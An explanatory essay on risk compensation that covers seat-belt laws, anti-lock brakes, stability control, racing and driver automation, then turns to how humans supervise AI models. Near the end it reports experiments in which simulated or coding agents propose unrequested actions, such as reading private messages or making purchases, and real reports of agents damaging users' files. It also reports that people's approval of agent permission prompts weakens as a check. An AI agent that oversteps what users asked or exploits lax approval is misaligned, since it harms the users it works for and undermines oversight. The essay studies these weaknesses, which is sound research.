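A rough calculation shows how large a rise in deaths outside cars to look for. In Cohen and Einav's data, average belt use in states without a law was about 30%, and the stricter kind of law raised it by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death in a crash by 45%, the figure the US government used, and crashes stay as frequent as before, raising belt use from 30% to 52% should reduce deaths inside cars by about 11%. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. For reckless driving to cancel this whole benefit, crashes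 of every kind would have to become about 11% more frequent, which would raise deaths outside cars by about 11%.

Early studies disagreed about whether drivers became more reckless after seat-belt laws. *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) analyzed monthly deaths from 1976 to mid-1986 in the first eight states to pass such laws. It compared people in front seats, whom the laws covered, with people in back seats or outside the car, and found that the laws reduced deaths among occupants. Harvey and Durbin's 1986 study of the British law found a significant increase in deaths outside the car. In New Jersey, Asch and colleagues found fewer deaths per accident after the law but significantly more accidents, much as Peltzman would have predicted.

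William Evans (not the Leonard Evans of the earlier sections) and John Graham published a broader study in 1991, using deaths in all 50 states up to 1987. They found that belt laws had reduced deaths inside cars by roughly as much as engineers would predict. They also found weak evidence that deaths had risen among some groups outside the car, but the increase was small compared with the number of lives saved. They warned that drivers might take several more years to finish adjusting.

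### Belt use is not random

Evans and Graham knew when each state had passed its law but had no figures for how many people wore belts. Cohen and Einav collected those figures for 1983 to 1997, mostly from surveys in which observers stood at intersections and counted. They could then study separately how much the laws raised belt use and how much belt use changed deaths.

The difficulty is that people have reasons for buckling up. They are more likely to do so where the roads or the weather are dangerous, and those are also the places where more people die. A simple comparison can therefore make belts look deadly. Cohen and Einav dealt with this in stages:

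| Comparison | Deaths inside the car | Deaths outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only changes in belt use that laws explain | −1.3% | −0.4% |

*Estimated change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 10%.*

The first row seems to support Peltzman and even implies that belts kill the people who wear them. Some earlier studies had reported similar results. The second row controls for lasting differences between states, such as climate. But a state might also promote belts because its roads have become more dangerous, so the third row uses only the part of belt use that the state's law predicts (economists call the law an "instrumental variable"). The last figure for deaths outside the car is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

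This method works only if states did not time their laws to match changes in road deaths, and if the laws affected deaths only by getting people to wear belts. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended on politics, such as whether a governor had filled the legislative session with gun control or revenue bills. They also looked for trends in deaths that might have prompted the laws and found none. The second condition is harder to check. If a law came with a general safety campaign, the campaign may have made drivers more careful, which would hide some risk compensation.

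Cohen and Einav conclude that there is no significant evidence of compensating behaviour. They got the same result when they counted only pedestrians and when they used the number of accidents in 17 states. But their estimate is imprecise. For a law that raises belt use from 30% to 52%, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% in deaths outside the car to a rise of about 11%, which is the rise a complete offset would require.

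Deaths inside the car are the stronger evidence against a complete offset. If crashes had become 11% more frequent, the same law would have cut those deaths by less than 2%. Cohen and Einav's estimate implies a cut of about 7%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 12%.

In one exception, Cohen and Einav found that the stricter laws were associated with about 8% more deaths outside the car when they related deaths directly to the laws and left out belt use. The increase disappears if the equation uses the death rate itself instead of its logarithm. They doubt that riskier driving explains the increase, since belt use had no such effect, but they have no other explanation.

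### Why the estimate of lives saved was below the official one

Under primary enforcement of a seat-belt law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while under secondary enforcement they can fine the driver only after stopping the car for something else. Cohen and Einav found that primary enforcement raised belt use by 22 percentage points and secondary enforcement by 11.

Cohen and Einav calculated that raising national seat-belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. If risk compensation accounted for the whole gap, it would offset about 46% to 73% of the officially estimated reduction in deaths.

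But Cohen and Einav trace the gap to how the government measured belt use. Its 45% figure came from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, while the national rate of 68% came from watching ordinary traffic. The two groups differ because less careful drivers are less likely to wear belts and more likely to crash. Applying a figure from one group to the other can overestimate the lives saved even if wearing a belt doesn't change how anyone drives.

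The same fact suggests that cautious drivers who had not bothered with a belt may obey a new law first, while the most dangerous drivers hold out. Early gains in belt use would then save fewer lives than later ones. Cohen and Einav tested for this pattern and did not find it, so it probably explains at most part of the gap.

### Newer data

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeats Cohen and Einav's analysis and then adds the years 1998 to 2019, when 21 more states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. It also uses a newer statistical method, because the older one can mislead when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time.

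In these estimates, primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by about 5% in the year they took effect and by just under 9% after four years or more, so there is no sign of the gradual loss of benefit through driver behavior that Wilde would expect. The estimated effects of secondary laws were weaker and depended on the method used.

Most of Anderson and colleagues' estimates show no increase in deaths outside the car. The exceptions are mainly estimates that give more weight to states with more people. In those estimates, states that switched from secondary to primary enforcement had about 14% more deaths outside the car in the original period. Adding the later years cuts this to a small and statistically insignificant rise, although the newer method brings it back to about 9%. They say the weighted results are consistent with risk compensation. The question remains open, but the evidence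 for an effect is not firm because it depends on the weighting.

### Watching drivers with and without belts

Death counts are only indirect evidence of how people drive. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law that raised belt use from 16% to 77%, and found no increase in risky driving. This is an unusually good test because about six in ten drivers had newly started wearing a belt.

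Fredrick Streff and E. Scott Geller ran an experiment on an oval clay track about 100 metres around. People drove a five-horsepower go-kart in two sets of 15 trials, with or without a belt, and half of them switched conditions between sets. In *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, Streff reported no difference between drivers who started with a belt and those who started without one, but people who changed from no belt to a belt drove significantly faster.

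Geller argues in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that this second comparison is the proper test. Risk compensation is about what people do when they feel safer than before, and someone who has only driven with a belt has nothing to compare it with. That point about the theory is fair, but it also suggests that the effect could fade once wearing a belt becomes normal, which a few minutes in a go-kart can't test. Drivers on an empty track also have no pedestrians to hit and little reason to fear for their lives.

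Adams relied on a Dutch study, probably Wiel Janssen's from 1994, of people who did not normally wear seat belts. When they had to wear one, they tended to drive faster and follow other cars more closely. Belt laws are meant to change these people's behavior, so the finding is more worrying than a similar result for habitual wearers. It is hard to reconcile with the results from Newfoundland, where a great many such people began wearing belts. Perhaps the response is real but too small to notice in ordinary traffic, or perhaps drivers behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

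### How much of the benefit drivers gave back

Maheshri and Winston think the offset is large. They compare studies of crashes, which find that belts reduce deaths by about 40% to 60%, with studies of whole states, which find reductions of about 10% or less. In their view, the crash studies exaggerate the benefit because they include only people who crashed, so they cannot show whether belts make drivers crash more often.

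That criticism is correct, but most of the apparent gap arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. The crash studies estimate what happens when one person puts on a belt. The state studies mostly estimate what happens when a legislature passes a law, and the laws changed the behaviour of only 11 to 22 people in every 100. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, a 22-point rise in belt use would reduce deaths by only about 11%, even with no risk compensation.

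An expected fall of 11% and an actual fall of 5% to 9% give a rough offset share of between about 0.2 and 0.6. The share is about 0.6 if we include the unexplained 8% rise in deaths outside the car and use the 6% fall inside it from the same equation. These figures probably overstate risk compensation because they include any shortfall that didn't come from changes in driving. Some of the shortfall may exist because most laws covered only the front seats, or because the drivers who obeyed were not the ones most likely to crash.

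Statistical error widens the range further. The 9% estimate from the longer data has a margin of error that runs from about 3% to 15%, which corresponds to an offset share from 0.75 to below zero. The evidence therefore fits a small offset, no offset, or the loss of half the benefit, but not Peltzman's original finding that drivers cancelled all of it.

The main estimates also measure deaths per mile, so they would miss any part of the offset that came from people driving more.

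## Anti-lock brakes and other aids that drivers can feel

Anti-lock brakes, unlike seat belts, change how a car drives. They are therefore a stronger test of risk compensation, because a driver can respond to better braking by driving faster or following the car in front more closely.

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver presses the pedal too hard, as most drivers do in an emergency. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. The system senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. A driver who keeps a firm foot on the pedal can then brake hard and steer at the same time.

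Anti-lock brakes worked very well on test tracks. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe trials by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in which the car stayed straight in all 494 straight-line emergency stops that expert drivers made with the system on. With it off, cars slewed sideways in at least some stops on every surface, including 72 of 88 on a very slippery road sealant. Anti-lock brakes also shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet roads. They lengthened stops on gravel by 28%, because they keep the wheels from locking, and locked wheels push up a mound of stones that slows the car.

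Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* cites a German engineer who predicted from such tests that fitting the brakes to every car would cut accidents with injuries or heavy damage by 10% to 15%. Such predictions assumed that drivers would keep the same speed and following distance. In a later track study, drivers chose their own speed. After practising with anti-lock brakes on wet surfaces, they drove slightly faster, and their emergency stops were as long as those with standard brakes. The extra speed offset the entire gain in stopping distance (an offset share of 1), although these drivers could still steer while braking.

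### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested Wilde's theory on taxi drivers in Munich. Few cars had anti-lock brakes at the time, but they had done well in trials. If Wilde is right, the brakes should not reduce accidents in the long run.

The researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes. This is a major strength of the study, because safety-conscious private motorists were more likely than others to have them.

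According to Wilde's account of the study, the company's cabs had 747 accidents from 1981 to 1983, and the rate was slightly but not significantly higher for cabs with anti-lock brakes. Drivers with these brakes caused somewhat fewer accidents but were in clearly more that were someone else's fault. One possible reason is that they stopped more sharply than the driver behind expected. Private cars in five American states show a similar pattern. On wet roads, those with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car in front and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

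In 1985 and 1986 the researchers used hidden recorders to measure the cabs' acceleration and braking, and observers posing as passengers rated 113 trips without knowing whether the cab had anti-lock brakes. Wilde reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes braked very hard more often, took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

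This is some of the best evidence for a large offset, but it doesn't show that the offset was complete. If the 747 accidents were split about evenly between the two kinds of cab, chance alone could produce a difference of around 15% in either direction, so the brakes might have reduced accidents by 10% without the study detecting it. The observers also rode in the cabs at least two years after the accident data ended.

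Accidents did fall after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. This drop is as consistent with the economic account as with homeostasis, and so are the effects of the workplace incentives that Wilde also cites.

In the second taxi study, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport, measured their speed, lane changes and gap to the vehicle in front, and matched the recordings to questionnaires that the drivers filled in on arrival. They expected drivers to compensate more for anti-lock brakes, which prevent accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. Issues in Science and Technology reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes did leave significantly shorter gaps. However, the drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, and taxi drivers heading for an airport are probably in more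 of a hurry than most motorists.

### Fewer collisions, more cars leaving the road

Crash records cover far more drivers. An early study by the Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for 1991 models without anti-lock brakes and the 1992 versions with them. It found no significant difference in the number or cost of claims, even in northern states in winter. An article in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that changes in how people drove had cancelled the whole benefit. Kahane and Dang point out that many claims come from low-speed bumps, which the brakes would hardly affect, and that a benefit in one kind of crash could have offset a harm in another.

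Kahane and Dang confirmed this by analysing American crashes from 1995 to 2007. They compared cars of the same make and model with and without anti-lock brakes. For each group, they divided the number of crashes that the brakes could plausibly affect, such as running off the road, by the number that the brakes should not affect, such as being hit while parked.

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | Crashes of all severities |
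|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | −17% |

*Estimated effect of anti-lock brakes on crashes of passenger cars.*

The only statistically significant changes in fatal crashes were the rise in cars running off the road and the fall in collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Both the benefit and the harm were larger on wet, snowy or icy roads, where anti-lock brakes are most likely to activate. At-fault collisions with other vehicles fell by 37% on those roads, while fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 34%.

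If the German forecast of 10% to 15% was fair, a 6% reduction gives an offset share of 0.4 to 0.6. Kahane and Dang found about the same reduction for crashes with non-fatal injuries as for all crashes. The total for fatal crashes, taken alone, looks like almost complete compensation. But as with seat belts, these figures also include any shortfall caused by the brakes themselves or by drivers using them wrongly.

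Like the seat-belt estimates, this method misses any offset from extra driving, which would increase both kinds of crash and leave the ratio the same. The comparison of fatal crashes also counts cars struck from behind among the crashes that the brakes should not affect. If anti-lock brakes make such crashes more common, the comparison makes the brakes look safer than they are.

Anti-lock brakes helped most in preventing collisions with the car in front, the kind of crash that following too closely causes. So even if ordinary motorists shortened their gaps as the Oslo taxi drivers did, they lost only part of the benefit. Higher speed is a more plausible cause of the extra run-off-road deaths, since a car that takes a bend too fast is likely to leave the road.

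### Speed, misuse and steering

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, tested whether drivers with anti-lock brakes go faster. At several sites on Ohio highways, they measured the speed of passing cars with a laser gun and filmed their licence plates to find out what brakes each car had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was never statistically significant, on wet or dry roads.

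The study by Mazzae and colleagues makes it hard to believe that most motorists drove much faster with anti-lock brakes, but it does not establish their broader conclusion that drivers do not adapt to the brakes in real traffic. They measured speed but not following distance, which is what differed in Oslo, and they collected data only in daylight. If careful people were more likely to own cars with the brakes, their caution could also have hidden some increase in speed.

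Misuse explains at least part of the early harm. Drivers learn to pump ordinary brakes on a slippery road, but pumping stops an anti-lock system from working properly. The pedal also vibrates noisily when the system activates. In one of the first accidents involving anti-lock brakes, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the vibration and took his foot off the pedal. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA, many drivers did not know what the system did or whether their car had it, and owners misunderstood it too.

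The harm also shrank over time. Charles Farmer and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes from 1993 to 1995. These cars had more crashes that killed their own occupants and fewer that killed other people, the reverse of what Peltzman reported for the 1966 safety rules. Farmer found no significant increase in run-off-road crashes for the same models from 1996 to 1998. By then NHTSA, carmakers and insurers were running campaigns to teach drivers to press the brake hard and keep pressing.

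Kahane and Dang's later estimate of 9%, based on much more data, suggests that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. Misuse explains a decline better than compensation does, because drivers who learn what better brakes can do should have more opportunity to exploit them. But compensation could also have declined if some early drivers overestimated the brakes, took too much risk, and then learned otherwise.

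The early increase was almost entirely among people who had been drinking, according to Harless and Hoffer, whose work Kahane and Dang summarise. In 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11% fewer. Harless and Hoffer blame poor understanding of the brakes, though the increase was greatest among drinkers who were young or had a history of risky driving. In Britain, TRL, a transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and among women in cars with the brakes, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggests that younger men may find it easier to press the pedal hard enough.

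Compensation may be similarly uneven. In a year of national records from Israel, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* linked the safety systems it examined to more speeding tickets, but only in cases that also involved parking tickets, which it treats as a sign of a tendency to break traffic rules. People who like to drive fast may also buy better-equipped cars, so the systems did not necessarily cause the speeding. Still, a small average response can hide a large one among the drivers most likely to crash.

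NHTSA also tested whether drivers were swerving off the road because anti-lock brakes let them steer while braking hard. With ordinary brakes, a car slides straight on if a panicking driver brakes hard and jerks the wheel. On a test track and in a simulator, drivers sometimes steered too sharply, but this rarely took them off the road. Faulty early hardware is also an unlikely cause, because the increase was about the same in cars with newer systems as in those with older ones.

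Kahane and Dang say they still have no convincing explanation for the remaining 9%. One possibility they raise is that, even with anti-lock brakes, hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can turn the car sideways. Fatal side impacts with trees, poles and other fixed objects rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads, which fits this account well. If this account is correct, some of the missing benefit is not due to risk compensation.

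### Why stability control kept its benefit

Electronic stability control deals with this kind of skid. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving. If the two differ, it brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back into line. It can act before the driver has noticed the danger, whereas anti-lock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal.

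A 2007 NHTSA evaluation, which Kahane and Dang summarise, compared vehicles that had both anti-lock brakes and stability control with vehicles of the same models that had only anti-lock brakes. Stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks (including vans and sport utility vehicles). It cut total fatal crashes by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks. These were early estimates, from the first models to have the system. Kahane and Dang combine them with the 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes from anti-lock brakes in cars, and estimate that a car with both systems has 30% fewer such crashes than a car with neither (1.09 × 0.64 is about 0.70).

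These reductions already include the effect of any change in drivers' behaviour, so they set an upper limit on the offset share. If stability control would have prevented every fatal run-off-road crash had drivers not responded to it, the expected reduction would be 100%. The actual reduction for cars was 36%, so their offset share would be 0.64. For light trucks it would be 0.30. No real system would prevent every such crash, so the true shares must be lower, unless people with the system also drove more.

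One explanation is that stability control does little to help drivers take bends faster, because it rarely acts in ordinary driving and often slows the car when it does. In this respect it resembles the shatterproof windscreen, which *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives as an example of a safety feature that does not invite faster driving. In terms of Hedlund's conditions, drivers may know that they have the system but have little reason to change how they drive.

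This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because anti-lock brakes seldom activate either. Engineering differences may matter more. Stability control needs no special technique, so drivers can't lose its benefit by pumping the brake pedal, and it corrects sideways slides, which anti-lock brakes don't. Some of the difference between the two systems would therefore exist even if nobody had changed how they drove, which makes the contrast weaker evidence about risk compensation than it first appears.

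A 1997 simulator experiment by Wiel Janssen and Hugh Thomas, described in Issues in Science and Technology, tested more directly how design affects compensation by comparing three collision-avoidance systems. In the first, the accelerator pedal became stiffer when the driver was less than four seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. Drivers using it spent less time within a second of the vehicle ahead, and they did not speed up. The second system also stiffened the pedal whenever the gap fell below one second. Drivers using it went faster and spent more time at such short distances, perhaps because two rules were harder to understand than one. The third system projected a red line onto the windscreen to show the car's braking distance, and in fog it led drivers to follow more closely than they did with no aid.

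### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing, Trammell's example of a strong incentive to compensate, also lacks many of the differences that complicate studies of ordinary roads. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) explains that competitors in NASCAR, the main American series, drive similar cars with compulsory safety equipment, have comparable skill and seldom race in the wet.

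Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 to study how racing drivers responded as their cars became safer. According to Jayski's *Study* (2007), a notice on a racing news site, they found that drivers became more reckless and had more accidents, but total injuries still fell. In the harm formula, the per-use rate p rose but severity s fell by more, so the offset share was below 1. Given the drivers' strong incentive to be reckless, this is notable evidence against the idea that compensation is usually complete. But the drivers may already have been close to the limit of what their cars could do, leaving them little room to take more risk.

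Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring racing drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes their finding that the device almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race increased. The restraint doesn't improve speed or control, so it is more like a seat belt than a better brake. Drivers responded to it anyway, perhaps because they crash much more often than ordinary motorists do.

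The rule worked very well for drivers, but the restraint did not protect spectators or pit crews. Pope and Tollison found that the extra accidents put both groups at greater risk.

### Partial driving automation

Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Drivers can respond to this help by paying less attention rather than going faster. This problem appeared earlier with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. Early versions did not react to stationary vehicles, and a simulator study found that drivers who relied on these systems were prone to hitting stopped cars because they were no longer watching the road closely.

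In July 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. In September, IIHS published two studies of drivers, each lasting a month. People were more likely to do other things, such as look at a phone, when using Volvo's system than when driving without it. Fourteen people who used Tesla's Autopilot learned to respond to its attention warnings quickly enough to stop them escalating, but kept doing other things between warnings.

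This looks like automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it is usually right. It raises the uncaught share u, because a distracted driver is less likely to correct the system's mistakes. NHTSA found the same weakness in real crashes. After reviewing 956 crashes, it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 and concluded that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving the system let them hand over.

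Tesla's own safety reports give a much lower crash rate per mile with Autopilot than the American average. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are much safer per mile than other roads, and Teslas are newer than the average car. A fair comparison would need similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with and without the system.

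## How reliable machines weaken human checking

Automation complacency affects drivers who look at their phones while the car steers itself, and it can also affect people who monitor a cockpit or check an AI model's work. The resulting rise in the uncaught share, u, can cancel some or all of the gain from a more reliable machine.

### Experiments in the cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) were the first to show experimentally that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's mistakes. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic routine checked for system faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The routine detected a constant share of faults for some volunteers and a varying share for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine noticed far fewer of the missed faults than the others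 did.

When the volunteers had nothing to do except monitor, they caught the faults the routine missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So their complacency depended on having other work to do. Pilots normally have other work, and so does a programmer who is planning the next task while an agent finishes the last one.

The steady routines included both good and poor ones, so the experiment shows that people pay less attention to predictable machines, not necessarily to better ones.

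Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice in place of their own judgement, and so overlook problems it did not flag or follow advice that is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. Telling staff to stay alert or adding a second reviewer may therefore not be enough to keep u low.

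### When less checking cancels out fewer errors

Suppose an AI model gets 5% of its outputs wrong and checkers catch 80% of the errors, leaving 1% of all outputs wrong and uncaught. A new model gets only 1% wrong. If the checkers stay as careful as before, 0.2% of outputs will be wrong and uncaught. If the company decides the new model needs no checking, the figure will be 1%, the same as with the old model, and the offset share will be 1.

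The gain disappears exactly because the error rate fell to a fifth of its old level and the checkers used to miss a fifth of the errors. If the old model had error rate p₁ and uncaught share u₁, dropping all checks breaks even when the new error rate is

p₂ = p₁ × u₁

If exposure and severity stay the same, total harm falls when the new error rate is below this level and rises when it is above. If the checkers had caught 95% of the old model's errors, the new model would need an error rate of 0.25% or lower for the company to drop the checks without increasing harm. If they had caught only half, an error rate of 2.5% would be enough.

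A company may also reduce checking rather than end it. If checkers catch 40% of the new model's errors instead of 80%, 0.6% of outputs have uncaught errors. That rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, half the expected fall to 0.2%, so the offset share is 0.5.

Complacency can do the most harm where people used to check well, because the share of errors they miss can't rise above 100%. If checkers catch 80% of errors, the missed share can grow fivefold, from 20% to 100%. If they catch only 10%, it can grow by about 11%, from 90% to 100%.

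Checking less may be a reasonable choice for the checkers. If each check takes two minutes, they find an error about every 50 minutes in the old model's work, but only about every four hours in the new model's.

This arithmetic assumes that both models' errors are equally harmful and equally easy to spot. If developers mostly removed the obvious errors, subtle ones make up more of those that remain, so a larger share goes uncaught even if people check just as carefully.

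### Good and bad advice for recruiters

A better machine can even lead a person to make more mistakes, according to a model by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter must decide whether each candidate is good or weak, and a machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Scores have density a·s^(a−1) among good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) among weak ones, where a is the machine's precision. At a = 1 the score is useless, and as a grows it becomes a perfect guide. If half the candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

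s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can rely on the score or study the application. Studying it takes effort equal to a fraction C of the value of a correct decision, and in the model it always reveals the right answer. Studying is worthwhile only if the chance above lies between C and 1 − C.

Let C be 0.1. With a machine that would be right 75% of the time on its own (a = 2), the recruiter relies on the score for 20% of candidates and gets 1% of all candidates wrong. With one that would be right 85% of the time (a of about 2.7), the recruiter relies on the score for 51% and gets 1.6% wrong. If the recruiter had kept studying the same range of scores, mistakes would have fallen to about 0.2%, so the offset share is about 1.7.

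The recruiter is still better off because the saved effort outweighs the extra mistakes, but an employer who cares only about mistakes is worse off. A much better machine lowers the mistake rate again, to about 0.7% if the machine would be right 97% of the time on its own.

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software job, the first 12 of them for practice, based only on the applicant's maths ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI advice or advice from one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

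| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| "Bad" AI | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| "Good" AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

*Estimates that control for recruiters' characteristics.*

Recruiters spent less time on each application with the good AI than with the bad one, and the difference is statistically clear, though they clicked on about the same number of sections. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the bad AI seems to have made people work harder, whereas the paper's title suggests that good advice made them lazy. Either way, a firm that replaced the bad AI with the good one should expect recruiters to spend over a third less time on each application.

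The evidence that this harmed their decisions is much weaker. Chance could easily explain the gap between 75.4% and 74.4% (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the bad AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their own judgement lowered this to 74%. Unaided recruiters were right less often than even the bad AI, so the theory's assumption that effort reveals the right answer fails badly here. Checking less can reduce errors when the checker is less accurate than the machine.

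Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The recruiters' instructions described the two AIs in slightly different words and gave different percentages, so it's unclear what caused the effect. Collins is more confident about the result for time and effort, and I agree. The experiment is decent evidence that people check a better AI less, but not that the extra errors they miss outweigh the errors the better AI avoids.

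### How coding-agent users treat permission prompts

Coding agents give their users far more to check. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

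A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to write code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

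Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The uncaught share rose only about 14%, from 0.83 to 0.95, because testers were already missing most of the commands at the start. If the same is true of ordinary users, human approval had already weakened as a check, and further complacency could do little extra damage. By the break-even rule, a model with a 5% error rate would have to improve only to about 4.3% to make up for losing these testers entirely.

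The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users, though. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the planted command was more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes would be. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline within a session.

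### Independent experiments in 2026

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the participant's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

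Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions. This figure may understate their care, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably consider harmless. They blocked about 68% of the other six actions.

Several differences could explain why these participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. They saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, and each prompt described in plain language what would happen, including the recipient or the amount of money. Supervision was also their only task, and Parasuraman and colleagues found very good detection under that condition. Participants should have refused seven of the 18 actions, so they were often reminded that the assistant could overstep. A user of a real coding agent sees many more prompts and has a reason to refuse one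 much less often.

Yan let some participants set rules in advance for whether the assistant could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first, or must never take it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked to approve every action, yet they felt just as much in control. Part of the rule-setting group joined after random assignment had ended, but it is still surprising that writing their own rules didn't make people stricter.

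In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. Although the researchers had warned them that the test covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects, missing about 61%.

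Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The time they spent was a much better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More skilled Python programmers fixed more defects, but programmers with more experience of using AI agents did no better than others.

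Programmers also seemed to become complacent after a single success. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had involved a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure, so a larger experiment might well find a smaller effect.

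People approve dangerous actions out of complacency, but also because they lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that human review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. Approval prompts usually show the command the agent wants to run but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user can't always judge the danger.

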